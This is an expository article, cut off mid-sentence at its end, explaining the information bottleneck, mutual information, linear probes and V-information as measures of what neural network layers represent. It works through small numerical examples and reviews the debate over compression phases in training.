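# The information bottleneck and computationally bounded decodability as measures of what neural network layers represent

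## What does it mean for a layer to contain information?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned often take one of these vectors and estimate how much it reveals about some property of the input, such as whether the photograph shows a lion or whether a certain word is a noun. Two kinds of measure quantify this. The information bottleneck uses mutual information, a quantity from the theory Shannon set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The newer V-information counts only what a restricted class of readers can extract. Both rest on the same few ideas about prediction, and much of the disagreement over them comes from different uses of the word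 "contain".

### Layers, features and probes

Let X be the input. The first layer applies a function to X to produce a vector of activations, and each later layer applies its own function to the previous layer's vector until the last layer produces the output. A layer's vector is its *representation*, written T, or T₁, T₂ and so on when the order of the layers matters. The functions are fixed after training, so the same X always gives the same T in a network without random noise. A *feature* Y is any property of the input that someone tries to read from T. It may be binary (whether a lion is present) or real-valued (the lion's distance from the camera), and it need not be the label the network learned to predict.

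Researchers usually read a feature with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict Y from T while the network stays frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes, which they compared to thermometers measuring the temperature at many places at once. For a feature with D possible values, the probe computes softmax(WT + b). The matrix W and the vector b turn the activations into D scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only W and b. This fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima where training could get stuck.

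### Uncertainty as the cost of prediction

A probe outputs probabilities, which can be scored with *log loss*. If a forecast gives probability q(y) to the true value y, its loss is −log₂ q(y) bits. For a fair coin, a forecast of ½ for each side has a loss of exactly 1 bit per toss. A forecast of 0.9 for heads has a loss of about 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 bits when tails does, for an average of 1.74. The expected loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

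That lowest expected loss is the *entropy* of Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values y. Entropy also has a meaning in terms of messages: as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, it is a lower bound on the average code length that someone needs to communicate the value to another party. A forecaster who sees T first can usually do better. The lowest expected loss is then the *conditional entropy* H(Y|T), which is the entropy of Y worked out separately for each value of T and then averaged. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*:

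I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

*On Experiments* (2025) derives the quantity this way, as the drop in the best achievable log loss that an observation brings. (For real-valued variables, integrals replace the sums.) Other loss functions would give other measures of benefit, but *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) gives a reason to choose log loss. It requires that processing the variable being predicted never increase the benefit of seeing the extra observation. If that variable has more than two possible values, log loss generates the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

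The forecaster who put 0.9 on heads paid 0.74 bits per toss more than necessary. This surplus is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the true distribution p and the forecast q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. It also links probes to mutual information. Nobody knows the true probabilities of Y given T in a real layer, so nobody can compute H(Y|T) directly. A researcher can, however, measure a probe's average log loss on fresh examples. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the expected value of that loss into two parts:

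expected log loss of the probe = H(Y|T) + average KL divergence of the probe's forecasts from the truth

The second part cannot be negative, so H(Y) minus the probe's loss is at most I(T;Y). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Parts of speech in their English data had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their probe's loss on BERT's vectors was 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about a word's part of speech, subject to sampling error. A probe may fail even on a layer that contains all the information about Y, so a high loss does not show that the information is missing.

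### A layer with four possible inputs

In a simple example, the input X is equally likely to be any of four pairs of binary digits: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Its entropy is therefore 2 bits. A layer keeps the first digit and drops the second, so it merges 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. Label A is the first digit of the input and label B is the second.

| Input X | Layer T | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
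| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without T, each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. If T is 0, the input is either 00 or 01. Label A is 0 in both cases, so a forecaster can predict it with certainty and zero loss. The same holds when T is 1, so H(A|T) = 0 and I(T;A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Label B is 0 for one of the two inputs and 1 for the other, so the best forecast is still ½ each. Therefore H(B|T) = 1 and I(T;B) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

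The layer keeps 1 of the 2 bits about its input in both calculations. This compression loses no information about label A but all of the information about label B, so its value depends on which label we want to predict. The information bottleneck objective rewards a layer for keeping information about Y and penalizes it for keeping information about X.

### Why depth cannot add information

No later layer can bring label B back, because every later layer receives the same value for 00 as for 01. The general form of this observation is the *data processing inequality*. If the variables form a chain Y → X → T₁ → T₂, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor, then

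I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y)

T₁ cannot carry more information about Y than X does, because anyone who has X can compute T₁ and predict Y from it. The two carry equal information about Y if the layer is invertible or discards only what does not help predict Y.

A deeper layer never has more Shannon information about the label than the input has. Alain and Bengio point out that for a classifier that detects lions, there is at most one bit to uncover, and it is already in the pixels. Yet when they fitted probes to the input and to sixteen successive blocks of ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

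Their method may account for some of that fall, because they kept the probes small by pooling each channel of a layer into a single number. This gave the probe 2,048 numbers at the last block and far fewer at the early ones. But six consecutive blocks in the middle of the network all have 1,024 channels, and the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across them. Something therefore improves along the network, and by the data processing inequality it can't be Shannon information about the label.

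Pimentel and colleagues took this point further by assuming that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words-in-context. This assumption is mild if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, because there are only countably many sentences, and even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would coincide with probability zero. It implies, without any experiment, that the vectors for a whole sentence determine the sentence and so contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. By the same reasoning, a lookup table that assigned random vectors to the words of every sentence would contain as much information about grammar as the trained model, so mutual information is a poor guide to what training has achieved.

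Deterministic processing cannot meaningfully add information in the classical sense. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing system, started with only the rules of a game and no human data, and reached superhuman play by computation alone. Finzi and colleagues list this conflict among three apparent paradoxes of information theory. They trace it to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in every position from the rules without effort.

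### Four claims in one word

The statement that a layer contains a feature can make any of four claims, and each calls for different evidence.

| Claim | What must be true | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is *present* | T and Y are statistically dependent | Mutual information, and with it the information bottleneck |
| A given decoder can *read* it | Some decoder in a stated family predicts Y better with T than without | V-information; the log loss or accuracy of a probe |
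| It is *cheap* to read | The decoder needs little data, computation or size | Description length, for some of these costs |
| The network *uses* it | The information in T makes a difference to the output | None of these measures; it takes an intervention on T |

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, draws closely related distinctions. It separates four aspects of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. The table has no row for usefulness because usefulness bears on which feature to study. For example, a rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form even if the texture doesn't help the rat find food. The table splits usable format into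 two rows because a decoder may be able to read a feature but need a lot of data to learn how. The review treats its distinctions as tools for different research projects, without ranking them. Baker and colleagues also informally polled researchers at a 2024 conference. Some said they thought of representations in terms of causal use but published on usability alone, and nobody reported the reverse.

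A layer can contain information that a particular kind of decoder cannot read. The signals that leave the retina carry the identity of the object in view, as Baker and colleagues note, but a linear decoder cannot recover it until the brain has processed them further. The four-input example shows the same thing. If a layer passes on both digits unchanged and the feature is whether they differ, the mutual information is 1 bit, because the two digits together determine the feature. A linear probe gains nothing from this layer, because no weighted sum of the digits predicts the feature better than a constant forecast of ½. If the next layer adds the product of the digits as a third number, a linear probe can gain the full bit, because the feature equals the sum of the digits minus twice their product. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers, while the V-information for linear probes rises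 from 0 to 1 bit.

Readability always depends on the reader. Another of the review's examples is an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key and the means to decrypt it. The extreme case is the pseudorandom generator from cryptography, a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If different seeds give different strings, the string contains all the information in the seed. But no efficient algorithm can recover the seed more than a negligible fraction of the time. An algorithm that did better could also rerun the program and tell its output from noise, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

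"Ease of extraction" is harder to define. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous account of it and warned that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function over the unit cube if it has enough units. Extraction can also be hard in different ways. One feature may take thousands of labelled examples to learn but almost no computation to read afterwards, and another may be the reverse, so a claim that a feature is hard to extract is uninformative unless it specifies which resource is needed.

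The four claims partly depend on one another. Information must be present for a decoder to read it or for the network to use it. But a feature that a linear probe cannot find may still influence the output, because the later layers of the network are a nonlinear decoder. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Mutual information, V-information and description length do not measure use either, since each depends only on the representations, the feature and, for the last two, the choice of decoder. Replacing every later layer with one that ignored the feature would leave all three scores unchanged.

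## What does the information bottleneck measure?

A representation T cannot have more information about a feature Y than the input X has, so an exact copy of X always maximizes I(T;Y). Ranking representations by I(T;Y) alone would put this copy first, even though copying involves no processing. The information bottleneck therefore also penalizes I(X;T), the information that T keeps about X.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from the problem of lossy compression. A transcript of a speech has far lower entropy than the recording, so a system that only has to preserve the words can discard most of the signal. Shannon's rate–distortion theory already gave the fewest bits needed for a tolerated level of error. But it requires a distortion function, which specifies how bad it is to replace each x with each t, and nobody knows the correct one for speech.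 Tishby and colleagues replaced this function with a second variable Y, which is the transcript if the words matter, or the speaker's identity if the speaker matters. The relevant part of X is whatever helps to predict Y.

The method looks for an *encoder* p(t|x), which gives the probability of each value t for each input x, that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The encoder may be random, but it has access only to X, so the variables form the chain Y → X → T. The number β ≥ 0 sets the relative weight of the two terms. At β = 5, for example, keeping one more bit about X is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.2 bits about Y.

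Mutual information was first chosen on intuitive grounds and was linked to a well-posed coding problem only later, according to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020). *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes that problem. An encoder observes a long sequence of inputs and sends a message to a decoder, which gives a probability forecast for each input's label and is scored by log loss. The minimum number of bits per input needed to keep the average loss at or below D is the smallest I(X;T) for which H(Y|T) ≤ D. So I(X;T) is the number of bits the encoder must send per input, and I(T;Y) is how much the message reduces the log loss. Both interpretations hold in the limit of long sequences and allow encoders and decoders of any complexity.

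### From sufficient statistics to a trade-off

Statisticians had an older concept of relevant compression. A function T of X is a *sufficient statistic* for Y if someone who knows T could not predict Y better by also seeing X. It is *minimal* if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so it discards as much of X as possible without losing information about Y.

This standard can be too strict. Suppose X has four equally likely values, for which the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. These probabilities all differ, so merging any two values of X loses information about Y. A minimal sufficient statistic must therefore distinguish all four values, which means keeping 2 bits about X. The average probability is 0.5, so H(Y) = 1 bit. The entropy of Y is 0.469 bits when the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.722 bits when it is 0.8 or 0.2. This gives H(Y|X) = 0.595 bits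 and I(X;Y) = 0.405 bits.

Now merge the first two inputs and the last two. The probabilities become 0.85 and 0.15, the entropy of Y within each pair is 0.610 bits, and I(T;Y) is 0.390 bits. The merger halves I(X;T) and costs only 0.014 bits about Y. Other mergers also halve I(X;T) but lose nearly everything about Y:

| Groups of inputs | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 2 | 0.405 | −0.023 |
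| {0.9, 0.8} and {0.2, 0.1} | 1 | 0.390 | −0.951 |
| {0.9, 0.2} and {0.8, 0.1} | 1 | 0.007 | 0.964 |
| {0.9, 0.1} and {0.8, 0.2} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that the bottleneck generalizes minimal sufficient statistics, which are the solutions with the smallest I(X;T) among all those that maximize I(T;Y). The bottleneck relaxes this definition by allowing I(T;Y) to fall below the maximum and the encoder to be random. For continuous inputs, according to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), the theorem behind this connection holds in only one direction, so minimizing the bottleneck objective has no formal connection to finding a minimal sufficient statistic.

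### The equations and the algorithm

At a minimum of the objective, no small change to the encoder can lower it. Tishby and colleagues differentiated the objective with respect to each p(t|x), under the constraint that the probabilities for each x sum to one, and set the result to zero. This gives

log [p(t|x) / p(t)] + β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] = c(x)

where c(x) does not depend on t. The first term is the contribution to I(X;T) of sending x to t. The second is the price of predicting Y from t when the input was really x, measured by the KL divergence. Solving for the encoder gives

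p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and D uses natural logarithms. An input is therefore likely to go to a value t that gives similar predictions about Y, and more likely to go to a t that many other inputs share. Nobody put the KL divergence into the problem as a distortion function. It follows from the objective, and its average is exactly the information lost, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). In the example, the divergence from the pair's forecast of 0.85 is 0.0157 bits for the first input and 0.0130 for the second. The average is the same 0.014 bits as before.

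The equation does not give the answer directly, because p(t) and p(y|t) themselves depend on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues solved it by iteration. From some initial guess, the algorithm repeats three steps until the values stop changing:

1. Compute p(t|x) for every input from the equation above, with the current p(t) and p(y|t).
2. Compute p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), the share of inputs that now goes to each t.
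3. Compute p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t), the average forecast of the inputs that go to t.

We can apply these steps to the same four inputs, with β = 5 and two values of T that each start with probability ½. The initial forecasts for Y = 1 are 0.6 for the first value and 0.4 for the second. The divergence of the 0.9 input is 0.226 nats from the first forecast and 0.551 nats from the second. Its weights are ½e^(−5×0.226) = 0.161 and ½e^(−5×0.551) = 0.032, so it goes to the first value with probability 0.835. For the other inputs, this probability is 0.771, 0.229 and 0.165. Step 2 leaves the probability of each value at ½, and step 3 moves the first forecast from 0.6 to 0.715. The next three rounds move that forecast to 0.822, 0.846 and 0.848, where it settles.

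The solution is slightly random. It assigns the 0.9 input to the first value with probability 0.999 and the 0.8 input with probability 0.994. I(X;T) is 0.969 bits, I(T;Y) is 0.385 bits, and the objective is −0.956, slightly lower than the −0.951 for the strict pairs.

The iteration converges because each step lowers the same function, which cannot fall below zero. It may not reach the best solution, because the function is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all of them together. In the example, the algorithm gets stuck if both initial forecasts are 0.5. Every input then goes to each value with probability ½, step 3 returns 0.5 again, and the algorithm stops at an objective of 0. These values satisfy all the equations. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) states that the equations are necessary for an optimal encoder but not sufficient.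 It also notes that the number of iterations rises sharply near critical values of β. In the example, each round multiplies a small difference between the two forecasts by about β/2, so the difference shrinks when β is below 2, grows when β is above 2, and hardly changes per round when β is close to 2.

It is less clear how much the starting point matters in practice. Strouse and Schwab (2016) say in *The deterministic information bottleneck* that the result does not seem to depend on it. Yet when they started the algorithm with most of the probability on a single value of T, it skipped many of the solutions with low I(T;Y) and, at the high end, fell slightly short of the full I(X;Y). It would therefore be sensible to run the method from several starting points.

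### The information curve

Solving the problem for every β and plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T) gives the *information curve*. Optimal encoders lie on the curve, and all others lie below it. At β = 0, the optimal encoder sends all inputs to the same value, so the curve is at the origin. As β grows, both quantities rise, and I(T;Y) levels off once it reaches I(X;Y). The slope at each point is 1/β, so as the representation gets more detailed, each further bit about the input adds less information about the label.

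The curve is smooth, but the representation can change abruptly along it. If each of the four inputs had to go entirely to one group, a single group would be best up to β = 2.56, the two pairs from there to about 70, and four separate inputs beyond that. For random encoders, the first split comes earlier, at β = 2. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the problem has an exact solution, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy set out. The optimal T is a linear projection of X plus noise, and β determines the projection's number of dimensions. Each direction i has a number λᵢ between 0 and 1, which is small if Y is highly informative about X in that direction. The direction enters the representation when β passes 1/(1 − λᵢ). For λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, this happens at β = 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10, so the best representation below 1.11 is pure noise.

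β does not always give access to the whole curve. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, examined the case where the input determines the label, as in many classification datasets. I(T;Y) can then equal I(X;T) until both reach H(Y), so the curve is a straight line of slope 1 followed by a horizontal line. Every β below 1 leads to the origin and every β above 1 leads to the corner where the lines meet, so no choice of β singles out a point between them. The points on the sloping part are also easy to reach in an uninteresting way. One can take a T that copies the label with some probability and is otherwise blank, which achieves optimal "compression" without finding any structure in the input.

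### Compression as storage

Strouse and Schwab objected to I(X;T) as a measure of compression. It equals H(T) − H(T|X), so an encoder can lower it by adding randomness. An encoder that spreads each input evenly over 256 values has an I(X;T) of zero, but storing its output takes 8 bits. In their early runs at low β, the standard algorithm consistently moved towards solutions of this kind. If the concern is the cost of storing T, the quantity to minimize is

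H(T) − β I(T;Y)

The *deterministic information bottleneck* algorithm assigns each input x to the single value t with the largest log p(t) − β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]. The first term favours values that already have many inputs, which keeps the number of values in use small.

The two objectives can rank encoders differently. At β = 5, the slightly random encoder from the four-input example scores better than the strict pairs on the original objective. But its H(T) is still 1 bit, so it scores worse on the deterministic objective, with −0.924 against −0.951 for the pairs (lower is better). On randomly generated distributions with 256 inputs and 32 labels, Strouse and Schwab found that the two methods did about equally well on the original objective, while the deterministic method did much better on its own objective and converged two to five times faster. They called for tests on real data.

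### Two bounds for large networks

The iterative algorithm needs the full table of p(x,y), which nobody has for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made the objective trainable by replacing both information terms with bounds that a network can compute. The paper maximizes I(T;Y) − β I(X;T). Here β multiplies I(X;T) instead of I(T;Y), so a larger β means more compression.

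The first bound is the one that every probe provides. A decoder network outputs a forecast q(y|t), and

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)]

As with a probe, a weak decoder makes the representation look less informative than it is. The second bound deals with p(t), the overall distribution of T, which would require an average over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed distribution r(t), usually a Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in every dimension:

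I(X;T) ≤ E[D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t))]

The gap in this bound is D(p(t) ‖ r(t)), so the representation looks more costly than it is whenever its overall distribution differs from the chosen Gaussian. Dropping the constant H(Y) and changing the sign gives a training loss:

average log loss of the decoder + β × average D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t))

For each input, the encoder network outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. During training, T is the mean plus noise scaled to match the covariance, so gradients can be computed through the random step. The loss can fall even if neither mutual information changes, because the decoder may improve or the distribution of T may move closer to the fixed Gaussian r. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) suggests that this fixed Gaussian may be a real handicap, because a related method without it compared favourably in experiments.

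On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method had an error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, Alemi and colleagues trained a bottleneck on features from an existing network, which had reached 80.4% accuracy by itself. The best bottleneck setting had an accuracy of 80.12% with an I(X;T) of about 45 bits, while β = 0 gave 78.87% at over 10,000 bits. These bit counts are upper bounds and can be far above the true values. If X is one of a million equally likely training images, I(X;T) cannot exceed log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The results support using the bottleneck to regularize training, but the bit counts are poor measurements of what the representation contains.

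### A layer as a point beside the curve

These methods all construct a representation, whereas Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed using the bottleneck to evaluate representations produced by ordinary training. Each layer T is a point on the *information plane*, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. The information curve lies on the same plane, and a layer's vertical distance from it is how much more information about the label an equally compressed representation could have kept. By the data processing inequality, later layers can only move down or to the left. A good network would move left by discarding information irrelevant to the label, while losing little I(T;Y).

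Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that moving left should help a network generalize to new data. They used an earlier theorem that bounds the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples. The bound is proportional to K/√n, where K is the number of values T can take, which they approximated as 2 to the power I(X;T). On this approximation, each extra bit about the input doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes four times as many examples. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalization, but the theorem only limits how large the error can be, so a network that compresses little may still generalize well. They also conjectured that the best places for layers are just after the critical values of β, where the optimal representation changes form. The paper contained no measurements, and its path of layers across the plane was a hypothesis.

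Comparing a layer with the curve requires knowing the joint distribution of inputs and labels, because the curve is a property of that distribution. A curve computed from a finite sample may be too optimistic at the end where representations keep the most detail. The comparison also requires measuring I(X;T), which is a serious problem for networks without random noise. Tishby and Zaslavsky observed that getting closer to the limit requires random mappings between layers. Both the layer's position and the curve depend on the label, so the same layer may be near the curve for the class of the image but far from the curve for the lion's distance from the camera.

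Kolchinsky and Tracey showed that when the input determines the label, the layers of an accurate classifier cannot have a strict trade-off between compression and prediction. Each layer must retain nearly all of H(Y), so the layers have about the same I(T;Y) and differ only in I(X;T).

A layer's position also does not show how easily a decoder can read the layer, because encrypting the layer would not change its position.

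### Language models on the information plane

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the idea to large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, or *token*, from the preceding ones. They followed OLMo2, an open family of models whose developers also released intermediate versions from training. X was the preceding context and Y was the text that followed. Whole contexts rarely repeat, so the main analysis reduced X and Y to a single token each, and other analyses used sequences of up to four tokens.

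The entropy estimator scales each activation vector to unit length, compares it with a set of random directions, and turns the similarities into probabilities. It then averages these probabilities over 10,000 text samples and takes the entropy of the average. Repeating this for each token separately gives the conditional entropy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output, I(T;Y), rose first, and information about the input, I(X;T), then fell at roughly the time the prediction loss levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but not the second. Across 47 open models, the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for I(T;Y) alone.

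The correlation is weak evidence that the models approach an optimal bottleneck. Conklin and colleagues used the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) instead of computing the information curve for their data, and they acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true limit. The line is a strict limit only if T depends on the text through X alone. When X is just the current token, T also depends on earlier tokens, so the data processing inequality no longer applies. Conklin and colleagues also claim only that their estimates are useful for comparing models on the same data, not that they match the true entropies.

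These models also may not compress much. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that even late layers contain very rich information. It points to the residual connections in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These connections add each layer's input to its output, which tends to carry information forward even when it isn't needed for the prediction.

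## Can mutual information show what a trained layer keeps?

Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted how a network's layers would lie on the information plane but did not measure this. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, made the measurements on a network small enough to run on every possible input. They reported that the network first fits the labels and then compresses the input during training. Other researchers challenged both the finding and its explanation, and the ensuing work showed that for an ordinary network without random noise, the exact value of I(X;T) is usually either infinite or constant throughout training.

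### Fitting and compression in a small network

Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, which represented 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, and all 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely. A rule unaffected by rotations of the sphere gave each input a probability of having label 1. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits. The network's layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The hidden neurons applied tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1 and is almost flat where its output is close to either limit. Training used *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates from each small batch of examples how to change the weights to lower the loss, then adjusts them slightly before the next batch.

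To calculate the mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with the number of its bin. A layer of three neurons then has 30³ = 27,000 possible values. They counted how often each value occurred with each input and each label, and repeated the procedure for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples.

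When training used 85% of the inputs, I(T;Y) rose during the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). I(X;T) then fell slowly over thousands of epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases. At the end of training, the layers were close to the information curve.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby based their explanation on the gradients, which determine how SGD moves the weights. For about 350 epochs, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights drifted in a consistent direction. After that, the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this diffusion spreads the weights as widely as a low training error permits. This would maximize H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer is known, and so minimize I(X;T).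 The second step is doubtful, because random weights need not discard information about the input. They noted themselves that in the lower layers even random weights keep most of the information about both the input and the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They also thought it explained the benefit of depth, since each layer only has to compress a little more than the one before. A network with six hidden layers had the full label information at its output within 400 epochs, whereas one with a single hidden layer did not reach good values in 10,000. But when the training sample was only 5% of the inputs, the layers lost information about the label during the compression phase. They thought the two phases were probably general, and said this should be checked on larger problems.

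### Saturation as a rival explanation

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested three claims: that training has these two phases, that compression causes good generalization, and that the randomness of SGD causes compression. They concluded that none is true in general.

Geiger (2020) reviewed these experiments and those of many other groups in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the function max(0, x), the compression disappeared. They got the same result on the original task with three estimators of mutual information. They attributed the compression to saturation, in which the outputs of tanh neurons pile up near −1 and 1 as weights grow during training, and so occupy fewer bins. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they spread over more bins as the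 weights grow.

The other two claims also had counterexamples. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no random variation between batches because it uses all the training examples at every step, produced the same compression. On generalization, Saxe and colleagues trained two deep linear networks to imitate another network. Neither compressed, although one generalized well and the other overfitted. A tanh network did compress, despite overfitting badly.

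Saxe and colleagues also reported a result more favourable to the original idea. When only part of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part, even when the total information about the input kept rising. But this compression happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

Tishby's group continued to work on the theory. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022), a dissertation written under Tishby, contains the 2017 paper and a 2019 manuscript with Painsky and Tishby on compression and generalization, neither of which had yet appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The 2017 paper already contained one possible defence, since it restricted its analysis to networks whose neurons have sigmoidal outputs, which, unlike ReLU outputs, can be treated as probabilities. Relying on that restriction protects the original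 result but means giving up the claim that it holds for deep learning in general.

Another defence is that the estimators missed compression in ReLU networks, and other groups found some evidence for this. Geiger reports that Noshad and colleagues used a hashing-based estimator and found compression with both tanh and ReLU. Chelombiev and colleagues adapted the bins to each layer and epoch, and found compression in some ReLU networks but not on average. A paper by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, also included in the dissertation, studied infinite ensembles of very wide networks and found no compression phase. In those ensembles, overfitting came with a rise in I(X;T) and a fall in I(T;Y). This fits the idea that surplus information about the input is harmful, but it does not support the two phases.

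### The exact value in a deterministic network

The experiments above all estimated I(X;T), but we can calculate its exact value for the 2017 network. In a network without noise, the input determines T. If different inputs also give different values of T, then T determines the input, and I(X;T) = H(X). For N equally likely inputs this is log₂ N, which is 12 bits for the network's 4,096 inputs.

A tanh layer almost always keeps its inputs distinct. Two inputs can give the same activations only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, and randomly drawn weights do so with probability zero. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a layer can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even if it has fewer neurons than the layer before. When the inputs stay distinct, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). On a plot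 of exact values, every hidden layer of the 2017 network would therefore stay at (12, 0.99) throughout training.

If the inputs are continuous, the exact value of I(X;T) is usually infinite. Suppose X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and T = tanh(X). Each further decimal digit of T gives about one more digit of X, or 3.3 bits, and the digits never end, so T carries infinite information about X. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the inputs have a continuous component and the neurons use tanh, sigmoid, or leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs). Their theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU, which can merge inputs because it sends all negative numbers to zero.

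Computers store activations with limited precision, so mutual information is finite in practice. But this hardly helps, because its upper limit would depend on the number format and would still be far above any value in the published plots.

### What binning measures

The curves in the 2017 paper show the mutual information between the input and the *binned* layer. Each input determines its bin, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the bins, H(Bin(T)), which is high when the inputs are spread over many bins and low when they share a few.

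In this example, a single neuron has weight w and eight equally likely inputs: ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and ±2. The bins are 1/15 wide, as in the 2017 experiment, and for ReLU they continue above 1.

| Weight w | tanh outputs for the four positive inputs | Binned information, tanh | Binned information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
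| 2 | 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.999 | 1.81 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | 0.987, 0.9999, 1.0000, 1.0000 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

In every row, the exact mutual information is 3 bits for tanh and 2 bits for ReLU, because ReLU maps all four negative inputs to zero. As the weight grows, the binned value for tanh rises and then falls, while the binned value for ReLU rises and stays high. Saxe and colleagues found the same difference, which appears here even though the exact information does not change. If the label is the sign of the input, the tanh neuron also keeps the full bit of information about the label in every row.

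The result also depends on the bin width. With bins a hundred times narrower, the mutual information for tanh at w = 2 rises back to 3 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the 2017 analysis with different bin widths, and the curves for all layers approached 12 bits as the bins narrowed.

The table shows two geometric effects. At w = 0.02 the outputs share bins because they all lie in a small region, and at w = 5 they share bins because they form two tight clusters. Geiger argues that most estimators respond to one or both of these effects. A penalty on large weights, for example, keeps the activations small. He reports that Chelombiev and colleagues found compression in ReLU networks trained with such a penalty, and that Elad and colleagues found it only when they used one.

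Saxe and colleagues also used kernel density estimation, which imagines Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around each activation vector. It gives an upper bound on the information between the input and the noisy vector:

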